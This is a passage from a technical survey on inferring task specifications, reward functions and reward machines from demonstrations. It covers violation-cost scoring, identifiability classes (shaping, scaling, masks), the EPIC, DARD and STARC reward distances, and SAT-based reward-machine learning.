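Under a pass-or-fail score, a run that touches red once gets the same failing score as a run that never leaves it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use a graded score instead. They define a run's violation cost as the smallest number of steps that must be deleted so that the rest satisfies the formula, with later steps counting for less. To score a formula, they add up the violation costs of the demonstrations and subtract the average total for the same number of random runs in the same environment. Lower scores are better. The formula "true" scores zero because no run can violate it.

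Their runs are infinite, but a finite version without discounting shows how the score behaves in World 1. For the rule G(not red), with the colourless start tile kept in each trace, the four equally likely random runs need 0, 0, 1 and 2 deletions, an average of 3/4. The demonstrations need none, so the rule scores −3/4 per demonstration, which is better than the score for "true". Adding G(not blue) doesn't change the score, because no run contains blue.

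When two formulas explain the behaviour equally well, Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer the one with fewer symbols. Their method would therefore leave blue out of the formula here, whereas the strictest-first search of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues would keep it in, although the demonstrations provide no evidence about water for either method to use.

Deleting steps can produce sequences that the environment does not allow, so environment-equivalent formulas do not always get the same score. For example, the second half of the rule "never red, and the first tile after the start is not yellow" is redundant in World 1, where the first tile is always plain or red. But deleting red from "start, red, yellow" leaves "start, yellow", which violates the second half, so this run needs two deletions. The random average rises to 1 and the longer rule scores −1, better than G(not red), although no run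 in World 1 satisfies one rule and violates the other. The difference comes from repairing traces by deletion, so a learner should not treat it as evidence about the task.

### A likelihood that ignores the environment

Calculating random satisfaction rates requires a model of the environment, which a learner may not have. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, propose a substitute that depends only on the formula. Each formula is a list of requirements joined by "and". N requirements can be true or false in 2^N combinations, which they treat as equally likely in the absence of further information. They therefore give a demonstration that meets all N requirements a likelihood proportional to 2^N under that formula. They present this as a stand-in for the true likelihood when the dynamics and the demonstrators' characteristics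 are unknown.

A has one requirement, B has two and C has three. Each run over plain to yellow therefore favours B over A, and C over B, by 2 to 1. After five runs, both ratios are 32 to 1. The preference for B over A happens to match the maximum-entropy result, because a random agent in World 1 avoids red exactly half the time. But every agent in World 1 always avoids blue, so the five runs give no reason to prefer C over B.

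More data makes this worse. After 20 runs, the odds favor C over B by more than a million to one. A prior against extra requirements can only delay the problem. Shah and colleagues' prior includes each possible "always" requirement with a fixed probability. Setting that probability to 1/33 would make B and C equally likely after five runs, but after a sixth the odds would favor C by 2 to 1.

The ranking also depends on the vocabulary. If the designer supplies a single fact, "liquid", that covers both lava and water, then "reach yellow and never touch liquid" has only two requirements, so it gets B's score even though it accepts exactly the same traces as C. Without an environment model, counting requirements is a workable default for favouring informative formulas over trivial ones, but it should not be used to decide whether a task forbids something the demonstrator could never have done.

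### Other reasons to avoid red

The ratio of 32 to 1 is based on the assumption that a demonstrator with task A is indifferent between plain and red and chooses afresh on every run. Real demonstrators may avoid red for reasons unrelated to the task. Suppose a demonstrator with task A has probability u of avoiding red on every run for such reasons. The probability of five plain runs under A is then u + (1 − u)/32. With u = 0.1, the ratio in favor of B falls from 32 to 1 to about 8 to 1, and more plain runs can never raise it above 10 to 1.

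Habit has a similar effect. A demonstrator may pick a route at random on the first run and then repeat it. Five runs from this person favour B by only 2 to 1, the same as one run. If the learner thinks there is a 10% chance that the demonstrator behaves this way, five runs favour B by 12.8 to 1, and the ratio can never exceed 20 to 1. Five people who each chose a route independently would favour B by 32 to 1. When runs are independent, collecting more of them can make up for a small sample. Each run doubles the odds in favour of B, so a learner who initially thought A a hundred times as likely as B would need seven runs to favour B.

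Differences in effort can explain the avoidance almost completely. If red tiles are sticky, so that a demonstrator with task A would choose plain 95% of the time to save effort, five plain runs favour B by only 1.3 to 1. The maximum-entropy likelihood ignores effort and would still give 32 to 1. Chou and colleagues' approach handles this case better because it treats a path as forbidden only if it would have taken less effort than the demonstrated one.

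Lack of skill calls for a different correction. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, give the example of an agent that heads for a yellow tile while a wind pushes it off course. The run fails, but it is reasonable to infer from the agent's actions that it was trying to reach yellow and avoid red. They also point out that the earlier maximum-entropy likelihood is valid only if the outcome of every move is certain or the agent fixes its actions in advance. Otherwise the model lets the agent's choices depend on chance events that have not happened yet, which makes the predicted agent too optimistic.

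In their revised model, the agent chooses each action using only what has happened so far, and favours actions with better prospects. A rationality coefficient θ sets the strength of this preference. At θ = 0 the agent acts at random, and as θ grows it approaches perfect play. In World 1, where the outcome of every move is certain, the model makes each accepted trace e^θ times as likely as each rejected one. At θ = 2, a demonstrator would succeed at task A 88% of the time and at the harder task B 71% of the time. Five runs over plain to yellow then favour B over A by about 11 to 1. The ratio is lower than 32 to 1 because an unskilled demonstrator would often fail at task B, which makes five clean runs less likely under B than they would be from an expert.

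Skill also affects which traces are possible in practice. If reaching red requires a jump that the demonstrator cannot make, their avoidance of red is no evidence against A, even though M allows the jump. The likelihood should then use only the actions in M that the demonstrator can perform. Kasenberg and Scheutz make the related point that a demonstrator may have been trying to bring about a rare event that never happened, so they also give a version of their score that uses the demonstrator's actions as well as the states reached.

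A demonstrator who does not know that red is an option avoids it for the same reason as one who cannot reach it. False beliefs can also provide evidence that the labels alone do not contain. Suppose the agent in World 1 could push against the wall and the recordings included its actions. A demonstrator who believed the wall had a gap might walk up to it and try to reach the blue tile. The trace would still satisfy either both B and C or neither, but the attempt would suggest that water is allowed. To use that evidence, a learner needs a demonstrator model that includes the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment, but the maximum-entropy model assumes these beliefs are correct.

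## How this compares with the identifiability of reward functions

Inferring reward functions from behaviour poses a similar problem, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same demonstrations. For several standard demonstrator models, researchers have worked out which rewards remain possible even with unlimited data. Some of these results apply to formulas almost unchanged. Others depend on rewards being numbers, whereas a specification can only accept or reject a behaviour.

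### Data sources and uses

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function R to everything that unlimited observation would reveal, such as how often an optimal agent produces each run, or how a person would rank every pair of runs. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ are in the same class if f(R₁) = f(R₂). No learner can tell the members of a class apart using that source alone, because the data would be the same for all of them.

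A use of the learned reward is also a function, g. It might return the best policy in some environment. The use tolerates the ambiguity of the data source if all members of a class give the same result:

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

The same test works for specifications. If the data are the verdicts on all four runs of World 1, two specifications are in the same class when they are environment-equivalent in World 1. The ambiguity between B and C doesn't matter for grading further runs in that world, but it does matter for grading runs in World 2.

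The test also ranks data sources by ambiguity. One source is less ambiguous than another if it splits some of the other's classes and merges none. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone when each separates some rewards that the other does not. Further processing of the data never reduces the ambiguity, since anything computed from f(R) is the same for every reward in a class.

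### Four ways to change a reward function

Skalse and colleagues describe the classes by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the data unchanged. Four of these changes matter most here. In the examples, an agent in World 1 gets 10 for stepping onto yellow and 0 for any other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward on the second step is multiplied by 0.9. A run that steps onto plain and then yellow is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a run that stays on plain is worth 0.

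Potential shaping gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let the first plain tile have potential 10 and everything else, including the states where a run ends, have potential 0. Stepping onto that tile now earns a reward of 9, going on to yellow earns 0, and staying on plain earns −10. The run to yellow still has a return of 9, and the run that stays on plain still has a return of 0. Someone who saw only the new rewards might think the demonstrator likes plain tiles and is indifferent to yellow. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

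Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. Doubling the rewards makes the two runs worth 18 and 0, which doesn't change their ranking.

Redistribution over successor states requires an action with an uncertain outcome. Suppose the floor is slippery, so an attempt to reach yellow succeeds half the time and otherwise leaves the agent on plain. Rewards of 10 for success and 0 for slipping average 5 per attempt, as do rewards of 4 for success and 6 for slipping. The agent can choose only whether to make the attempt, so it behaves the same way under both, even though the second gives a higher reward for slipping than for success. Redistribution covers every change that preserves the average reward of each action in each state.

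A mask lets the reward vary freely on a chosen set of transitions and nowhere else. In World 1, a wall makes the step from the start tile to blue impossible. An agent on blue could easily step to yellow, but no run reaches blue. Both steps are unreachable, meaning that no run from the start contains them, so setting either reward to 1,000 or −1,000 makes no difference to any run. For the impossible step, this change is also a redistribution, because an outcome with probability zero does not affect the average.

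### Near-optimal demonstrators

A demonstrator who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about a reward than one who never does. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βA), where A is the action's value minus that of the best action and β measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses better actions. Suppose β is 1 and a demonstrator on plain moves to yellow 88% of the time and stays 12% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12 is about 2, so moving to yellow must be worth about 2 more than staying. A perfect demonstrator would always move to yellow, which would show only that moving is worth more. The maximum causal entropy model, which Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia adapted to specifications, is similar, but its demonstrator also accounts for the randomness of their own later actions.

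These probabilities show how the actions in one state compare, but they give no information about how good the state is overall. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make this exact for maximum causal entropy demonstrators when the reward depends only on the state and action. Choose any number v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces the observed policy π and makes v(s) the value of each state:

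R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the next state)

Here λ is 1/β. Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but the action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy gives only n × (k − 1) independent numbers. That leaves n numbers free. In World 1 the agent has two choices on each of three tiles (start, plain and red). If the agent can earn nothing after the run ends, there are six rewards, three observed probabilities and three free numbers.

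Setting v to zero everywhere gives a simple member of the class, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses as a representative. With λ = 1, each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability, so moving to yellow has a reward of −0.13 and staying has a reward of −2.12. This reward function reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour in the same environment, but it includes all later consequences in the immediate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) also uses a normalisation to select one member of the class. Like a preference for short formulas, such a convention makes the answer unique without adding evidence.

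When the reward may also depend on the next state, Skalse and colleagues prove that either model's policy determines the reward up to shaping and redistribution. Recorded runs determine it only up to these and a mask of unreachable transitions, meaning that the rewards on those transitions could take any value. Near-optimal demonstrators take every action some of the time, so with enough recordings they visit every reachable state, but the recordings don't show what they would do in a state that no run can reach.

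Scaling is missing from this list because the result assumes that β is known. If β stays at 1, doubling the rewards would raise the demonstrator's 88% to 98%, a change that would be visible in the recordings. Halving β at the same time would bring it back to 88%. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, makes this point about rescaling. It also warns that adding a constant to every reward is harmless only when the length of a run is fixed or otherwise controlled. Each run in World 1 has two steps, so the constant adds the same amount to each run's total reward. If the agent could end a run early, a bonus for every step would encourage it to prolong the run.

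Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these results to new settings, but the classes have stayed much the same. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers infinite sets of states and actions, and shows that demonstrations determine the reward up to shaping and changes that have zero probability of affecting the optimal policy's runs. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) likewise shows that, for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator, the reward can take any value in states that the demonstrator never visits. A better algorithm would not help, because no estimator that uses only the runs can separate two rewards that lead to the same distribution of runs (*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, 2026).

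### Optimal demonstrators and the places they avoid

An optimal demonstrator may never enter parts of the environment they could easily reach. Skalse and colleagues assume that such a demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time, so any action the demonstrator never takes in a visited state must be worse than the ones they do take there. The recordings then show which actions are best in each visited state, but not how much better they are. If a demonstrator on plain always moves to yellow for a reward of 10, the reward for staying could be 9.99 or −1,000.

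The unvisited states are less constrained, but the rewards there are not completely free. Suppose the demonstrator always goes over plain to yellow, which is worth 9, and never steps on red. Let r be the reward for stepping onto red and q the best reward available from there. Avoiding red is the only optimal choice if

r + 0.9q < 9

The reward for leaving red for yellow could be 1,000, as long as the penalty for stepping onto red is more than 891. Either number can take any value if the other keeps the red route worse than the plain one. No such constraint applies to blue, because no choice in World 1 leads to it. This is why Skalse and colleagues allow a mask of unreachable transitions but not of everything the demonstrator leaves unvisited.

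Even this bound depends on the demonstrator using every optimal route. If a demonstrator could be indifferent between two routes and still always take the same one, a reward of zero everywhere would fit any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues accept that this assumption may be strong. People who keep to one route out of habit would violate it.

The remaining ambiguity is harmless for someone who only wants an optimal policy in the same environment. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the common data sources are sufficient for this purpose, including runs from optimal and near-optimal demonstrators. Error-free rankings of runs and parts of runs are a notable exception. Ranking outcome X above Y and Y above Z does not show whether a person would prefer Y to an even chance of X or Z. Rankings with occasional errors can be more informative if errors become more common as the outcomes get closer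 in value, because the error rate then shows the size of the difference.

### Rewards and verdicts side by side

A specification can be written as a reward of 1 at the end of an accepted run and 0 at the end of a rejected one. Without discounting, allowing only these two values removes most of the freedom to change the reward. Doubling it would give an accepted run 2, which is not allowed. Shaping changes the total for every run from the same start by the same amount, so if some of those runs are accepted and others rejected, that amount must be zero.

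The one exception is a task that gives every possible trace the same verdict. Adding or subtracting 1 then switches between universal success and universal failure. A demonstrator has no reason to prefer any action if the task cannot fail or if it cannot succeed, so demonstrations of the two tasks look alike.

Redistribution has a counterpart when chance affects the outcome. Suppose an agent can either walk away or end the run by tossing a fair coin. The specifications "the run ends on heads" and "the run ends on tails" disagree on possible traces, so they are not environment-equivalent. But a toss satisfies each with probability one half, so a demonstrator who cannot control the coin will toss it equally often for both. Telling them apart would require further information, such as a label marking a run as a success. The earlier maximum-entropy likelihood, which treats chance events as the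 agent's choices, would favour the specification that matches the side that came up more often.

This complication does not arise in World 1 and World 2, where moves never fail. There, unlimited runs from a near-optimal demonstrator would identify a specification up to environment-equivalence, except for tasks that always or never succeed.

| Freedom in the reward | After unlimited near-optimal runs | After unlimited optimal runs | Counterpart for specifications |
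|---|---|---|---|
| Mask of unreachable transitions | remains | remains | verdicts on impossible traces |
| Potential shaping | remains | remains | none, unless every possible trace gets the same verdict |
| Positive scaling | disappears if β is known | remains | none |
| Redistribution over successor states | remains | remains | only where chance affects the outcome |
| Rewards in reachable states that the demonstrator avoids | does not arise | limited by inequalities | verdicts on unreached traces, limited by what the avoidance implies |

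The coin also illustrates the last row. Suppose a demonstrator can always succeed by walking down a corridor, or can enter a room where a coin toss ends the run. If an optimal demonstrator uses every optimal route but never enters the room, at least one side of the coin must count as a failure. This rules out only the case where both sides succeed, and leaves three others: only heads fails, only tails fails, or both fail.

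### Measuring the distance between rewards

When researchers measure how close a learned reward is to the true one, they have to decide whether rewards for impossible moves should count. Comparing the reward values directly is misleading, because shaping can change them greatly without affecting behaviour. Researchers therefore use pseudometrics, which can assign a distance of zero to two different functions, as *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains.

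Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced one called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It first converts each reward into a standard form:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are states drawn independently and A is a random action. Shaping does not change the value of this expression. For example, if shaping lowers the reward for every move out of s by 10, it also lowers the average of R(s, A, S′) by 10, and subtracting that average cancels the change. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards and defines the distance as √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 if the rewards correlate perfectly and 1 if they are exact opposites.

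Because S and S′ are independent, the calculation includes jumps that no action could cause. Gleave and colleagues include them on purpose, since a move that is impossible in training may become possible later. In their example, a user prefers state X to Y and Y to Z, but the learned reward ranks X first, Z second and Y last. An agent following either ranking goes to X. If X became unreachable, an agent with the learned reward would go to Z, the user's least favourite state.

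The drawback is that a learned reward may have arbitrary values for moves that never appeared in its training data. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. Their alternative, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), samples next states from a model of the environment, so it mostly compares rewards on possible moves. One term in its formula can still involve slightly unrealistic moves.

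They tested both distances with a reward that matched a shaped version of the true one on feasible moves but was random noise on all others. In a simulated task where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls, the distance between this reward and the true one was 0 under DARD and about 0.64 under EPIC. The noise did no harm in that environment, where agents trained on this reward scored 12.2 on average, compared with 12.0 for agents trained on the shaped reward without the noise.

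EPIC sometimes ranked learned rewards in the wrong order. On a robot-arm task, it placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one fitted directly to reward values (distances of 0.165 and 0.182, using transitions sampled with random actions). But agents trained on the first scored 33, compared with 82 for the second, and DARD ranked the two correctly. Wulfe and colleagues caution that DARD is suitable only when the dynamics will stay much the same, and that it works poorly where neighbouring transitions all have nearly equal rewards.

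The same choice arises for formulas. Of the 16 two-tile sequences, A and B disagree on two, and so do B and C, so a distance that counts all 16 places B equally far from A and C. If the distance counts only the four sequences possible in World 1, A and B disagree on one of them and B and C on none. The zero distance between B and C is useful for predicting verdicts in World 1, but someone planning to remove the wall couldn't tell from it that B and C differ about water.

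EPIC and DARD both ignore shaping and scaling, but neither fully allows for redistribution. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of distances that allows for all three. These distances are zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment, which happens when the rewards differ only by shaping, scaling and redistribution. A small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, and a large one guarantees that some loss is possible. The second guarantee depends on the environment being fixed. Gleave and colleagues point out that in an environment that moves the agent at random whatever it does, even completely different rewards cause no loss.

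### What history adds

Masks correspond to verdicts on impossible traces only if the state contains enough memory. For example, suppose a corridor has four tiles, in order: a plain start tile, a tile with a key, another plain tile and a door. The agent moves one tile at a time, and the run ends at the door. One candidate task is F door, "reach the door". The other is F door and ((not door) U key), "reach the door, but only after visiting the key".

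Every run that reaches the door has already crossed the key tile, so the two tasks are environment-equivalent. They differ on traces such as "plain, door", where the agent reaches the door without the key. Every successful run includes the move from the second plain tile to the door, and all the other moves between neighbouring tiles are also reachable. A reward on single moves must give the same value to entering the door whether or not the agent has the key, so no mask of unreachable transitions can turn one task into the other.

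Penalising the impossible jump from the start tile over the key would not solve the problem, because it would also penalise an agent that made the jump, went back for the key and then reached the door, a sequence that both tasks accept.

Adding one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has visited the key, solves this problem. The four tiles and two values of the bit make eight combined states, of which the agent can reach five. "At the door without the key" is one of the three it cannot reach. A reward for F door gives 1 for entering that state, and a reward for the stricter task gives 0. The two rewards now differ by a mask of an unreachable transition.

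The memory needed depends on the candidate formulas. One bit is enough for this pair, but a rule about the order of three objects may need more. A model checker combines the states of the environment with those of the automata for both formulas, and these combined states always contain enough memory. In the extreme case, the state can record the whole history, so each trace leads to its own final state. Changing the verdicts on impossible traces is then the same as masking the unreachable moves into their final states.

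In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) note that most methods for inferring rewards are designed for rewards that depend only on the current state. They add history to the demonstrations so that they can infer reward machines. A reward machine's current node serves as its memory. Given that node and the current label, the reward does not depend on earlier labels, as *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) explains.

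Memory also allows more kinds of reward shaping. In the corridor, a reward machine could reward the agent for picking up the key and subtract a reward of equal discounted value at the end of the run, without changing which behaviour is optimal. Skalse and colleagues expect history-dependent shaping of this kind to create new ambiguities, which their theorems do not cover.

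## Reward machines that lead to the same optimal behaviour

In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) study rewards that depend on history. Their learner is given the environment, its labels and an expert's behaviour, but not the rewards or the expert's progress through the task. They define which reward machines remain possible given this information, and present an algorithm that finds one of them from histories of limited length.

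### Behaviour after each possible history

A reward machine has a finite set of nodes, including a start node, and a set of input labels. For each node and label, a transition function gives the next node and an output function gives a reward.

In the main example, an agent patrols rooms A, B, C and D in order on a grid of 16 tiles, where moves occasionally slip. The reward machine has four nodes, u₀ to u₃, which track the room to visit next. At u₀ the next room is A, and reading the label A moves the machine to u₁. Reading D at u₃ completes the round, gives a reward of 1 and returns the machine to u₀. All other transitions give no reward, and any label other than the next room's leaves the node unchanged.

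The product of the machine and the environment M has a state (s, u) for each tile s and node u, so the patrol task has at most 16 × 4 = 64 states. When the agent steps onto a new tile, the machine reads that tile's label and moves to the next node. The reward depends only on the current node and the new tile's label, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. The expert follows a policy π(a | s, u), the probability of each action a on tile s at node u. This policy maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, as in the maximum causal entropy model.

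The learner cannot see u, so it has to describe the expert's behaviour in terms of label histories. The prefix tree policy does this:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, the node that the machine reaches after reading σ)

It covers every label history σ that is possible in M and every tile s on which such a history can end. For example, an agent on a tile in room B should go to C next if its history is AB, but to D if it has since visited C and returned (history ABCB). The prefix tree policy has a separate action distribution for each of these histories.

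Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in M if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy. If two machines give the same rewards along every label sequence possible in M, they are policy-equivalent, because the expert faces the same choices under both. Rewards on impossible sequences can therefore vary freely. Policy-equivalent machines may also give different rewards on possible sequences. Shehab and colleagues point out that for a machine with a single node, policy-equivalence reduces to the usual notion in inverse reinforcement learning, which treats rewards that differ only by potential shaping as equivalent.

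### From pairs of histories to the smallest machine

The expert's action probabilities depend only on the tile and the node. If the expert behaves differently on the same tile after two histories, such as AB and ABCB, those histories must lead to different nodes. The converse does not hold, because two nodes can produce the same behaviour.

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Choose a maximum length and collect all pairs of histories up to that length after which the expert behaves differently on the same tile.
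2. Create a yes-or-no variable for every possible arrow "label k leads from node i to node j". Four nodes and four labels give 64 variables.
3. Require each node to have exactly one outgoing arrow per label, and require the two histories in each pair to end at different nodes. An optional rule says that repeating a label never moves the machine again, which suits tasks where the time spent in a room does not matter.
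4. Pass these constraints to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for values of yes-or-no variables that meet every constraint. Start with one node and add another each time the solver finds no solution.
5. Use standard inverse reinforcement learning to find rewards for the arrows that make the observed behaviour optimal.

One pair is enough to rule out a machine with a single node, but the pairs give no information about labels that never occur. Suppose the label set for World 1 includes blue. No possible history contains blue, so no pair limits where the blue arrows lead. A three-node machine has 3³ = 27 ways to place them, or 10 if repeating a label must never move the machine again. All of these machines are policy-equivalent in World 1 if their other arrows and rewards are the same. How the learned machine responds to blue then depends on which solution the solver returns.

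The algorithm also needs exact action probabilities, which a finite set of recordings cannot provide. Estimated probabilities differ by chance even after two histories that lead to the same node, so the algorithm will wrongly separate some pairs of histories. For recorded demonstrations, Shehab and colleagues therefore use a weighted version of the solver, which can violate some constraints for a penalty. They applied their approach to a simulated robot arm and to recordings of mice navigating.

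### How long the histories need to be

Histories can be arbitrarily long, but Shehab and colleagues prove that a length of |S| × u² is enough, where |S| is the number of states in M and u is an upper limit on the number of nodes. They show this by cutting out loops, as in the earlier argument about separating traces.

Suppose a learned machine satisfies every constraint from histories up to that length but violates one from a longer pair, σ and σ′. Both histories end on the same tile and the expert behaves differently after them, yet the learned machine ends at the same node after both. If we follow σ through the environment, the true machine and the learned machine together, and cut out every loop in their combined states, the shortened history has at most |S| × u² labels and ends on the same tile and at the same nodes of both machines as σ.

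We can shorten σ′ in the same way. The two shortened histories lead to the same nodes of the true machine as the originals, so the expert still behaves differently after one than after the other. But both still lead to the same node of the learned machine. The learned machine therefore violates a constraint from a short pair, which contradicts the assumption.

For the patrol task the bound is 16 × 4² = 256, but histories of length 6 were enough. The other tasks also used histories far shorter than their bounds:

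| Task | States | Node limit | Bound on length | Length used | Pairs | Machines found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 6, all renamings of the true one |
| Patrol with hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | only renamings of the true one |
| Block stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 2, both renamings of the true one |
| Block stacking with a bad state | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | 24,763 | more than 1,000 |

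In the block-stacking task, a robot has three coloured blocks and three piles, and must produce arrangements a, b and c in that order. The solver took less than three seconds on each task in the table. Removing the rule about repeated labels gave the same result on the patrol task, but increased the number of pairs from 7,264 to 168,341 and the solving time from 0.8 seconds to about seven.

The bound covers the worst combination of environment and machine, and the patrol task is far from that case. The start node of its machine is fixed, and the other three can swap names in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, which accounts for all six solutions. The true machine satisfies the constraints at every history length, so it must be one of the six. Since the six differ only in their node names, longer histories could not eliminate any of them. A learner can therefore stop well before the bound if the remaining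 machines differ only in their node names.

This check depends on the node limit being right. If the only known limit on the patrol machine were eight nodes, the bound would rise to 16 × 8² = 1,024. The check would also have to cover larger machines, some of which might still differ on longer histories.

### When success and failure look the same

In the last task in the table, the robot must produce arrangement a and then b without passing through arrangement d. The label I marks all other arrangements. If the robot succeeds, the machine moves to node u₂ and stays there, giving a reward of 1 at every step. If the robot passes through d, the machine gives a reward of 0.2 immediately, then stays in node u₃ and gives no further reward.

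Once the robot has reached u₂ or u₃, its actions no longer affect its reward, so the expert moves blocks at random. The histories "a, I, b" and "a, I, d, b" both end in arrangement b, the first after a success and the second after a failure. The expert behaves the same way after both, so the solver does not have to separate them. Longer histories don't distinguish success from failure either, because the behaviour stays random forever.

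With a limit of four nodes, Shehab and colleagues found more than 1,000 machines that fit. The constraints leave the arrows between the success and failure nodes almost completely free. For example, one of these machines moves from success to failure the next time the robot produces an arrangement labelled I. With a limit of three nodes, the solver found only one machine, not counting copies with the nodes renamed.

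A three-node machine can fit by using the same node for success and failure. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step from arrival onwards has a discounted value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The machine could therefore give a reward of 10 for reaching b after a, 0.2 for reaching d, and nothing afterwards. Every choice before the machine enters the shared node has the same value as under the true machine, so the expert still steers towards b and away from d.

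Policy-equivalent machines can therefore classify possible traces differently. If u₂ means "accept" and u₃ means "reject", the true machine accepts "a, I, b" and rejects "a, I, d, b". A machine that ends at the same node after both traces must accept both or reject both. Unlike the traces on which B and C differ in World 1, both of these are possible, and a near-optimal expert will sometimes produce the rejected one. The observed behaviour shows that the expert prefers b to d, but not which outcome counts as success, much as demonstrations of a task that always succeeds look like demonstrations of one that never does.

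Preferring small machines makes the answer unique, but the resulting machine doesn't record whether the robot succeeded. It can still reproduce the expert's behaviour in the same block world. However, an engineer who used its final node to check completed runs could not tell the successful ones from those that had passed through d.

### Learning from observed rewards

An agent that sees its own rewards can tell these outcomes apart, because success earns a reward of 1 at every step and failure earns none. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) studies this setting. The agent keeps a provisional reward machine and uses it while learning to act. Whenever the rewards in an episode differ from the machine's output, the agent stores that episode as a counterexample. It then replaces the machine with the smallest one that reproduces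 the rewards in all stored episodes.

Deciding whether a machine with at most k nodes exists is NP-complete, so no known method finds the smallest machine quickly in every case. Xu and colleagues use a SAT solver and switch to faster approximate methods for larger problems.

Xu and colleagues prove that the agent almost surely converges to an optimal policy in the limit, provided that it can find the smallest machine and that episodes are long enough. The learned machine also converges to one that encodes the true reward function, that is, one that outputs the right rewards for every sequence of moves the environment allows. They note that several machines may meet this condition. These machines agree on all label sequences that can occur but may differ on those that cannot. To simplify the presentation, they assume that only one machine encodes the rewards, though they say the algorithm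 also works without this assumption.

Observed rewards therefore resolve the bad-state case but not the question about blue tiles in World 1. In the terms used for specifications, observed rewards can identify a task up to environment-equivalence if the machine gives a reward of 1 at the end of an accepted run and 0 at the end of a rejected one. Observed behaviour identifies a machine only up to policy-equivalence, which can leave more candidates.

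In one of their test tasks, a car must drive from one point to another while obeying right-of-way rules. It must stop for exactly one time unit at intersections when on an ordinary road, and must not stop at all when on a priority road. A violation sends the machine to a node from which the car can never earn the reward. Under the demonstrator model of Shehab and colleagues, an expert would drive at random after a violation, and also after arriving if no further reward were available. A learner given only the driving could then confuse the two outcomes, but one given the rewards could distinguish them because only a successful trip receives a reward of 1.

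### Unknown labels and chosen queries

Both methods take the label of each tile as given. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops this assumption. Its learner receives routes over the tiles and the expert's action probabilities after each one, and has to infer the labels and the machine together. The SAT problem gains a variable for each combination of tile and label. The loop-cutting proof still works, so the bound remains |S| × u².

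When the learner doesn't know the labels, many more candidates fit at a given length. In the patrol task, routes of length 6 left 1,152 solutions, compared with six when the learner knew the labels. Routes of length 9 reduced this to 36, all renamings of the true solution, because the three nodes can be renamed in six ways and so can the three labels. But length 9 produced 382,000 routes and about 414 million pairs, which took up almost 25 GB of memory.

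Shehab and colleagues let the learner choose which routes to ask about, so that it doesn't have to collect every route. The learner samples the remaining candidates and looks for two routes that end on the same tile and that about half of the sampled candidates put at the same node. It then asks how the expert behaves after each route. If the behaviour differs, every candidate that puts both routes at the same node is wrong. If the behaviour is the same, the learner cannot eliminate any candidate, because different nodes can lead to the same behaviour.

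The learner could query up to 250 pairs at each length. Using samples of 200, it narrowed the 1,152 candidates to the 36 correct solutions by length 13 in 96.6% of 30 trials. With randomly chosen pairs, an average of 378 candidates remained at that length. Choosing the queries also cut the memory needed for the pairs to about 0.15 GB and roughly halved the running time compared with collecting every route up to length 9.

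In a second task, a warehouse robot moved back and forth between a pick-up point and a drop-off point while avoiding four dangerous tiles. More than 150,000 candidates fitted the routes of length 3, and the learner kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100 candidates, all 15 trials reached the 12 correct solutions by length 12, while random queries had made no useful progress by length 20. Like the block-stacking task with a bad state, this task has a forbidden zone, but it has no final success after which the robot could act at random. A robot that has followed the rules always has another trip to make, so its behaviour continues to provide evidence about the reward machine.

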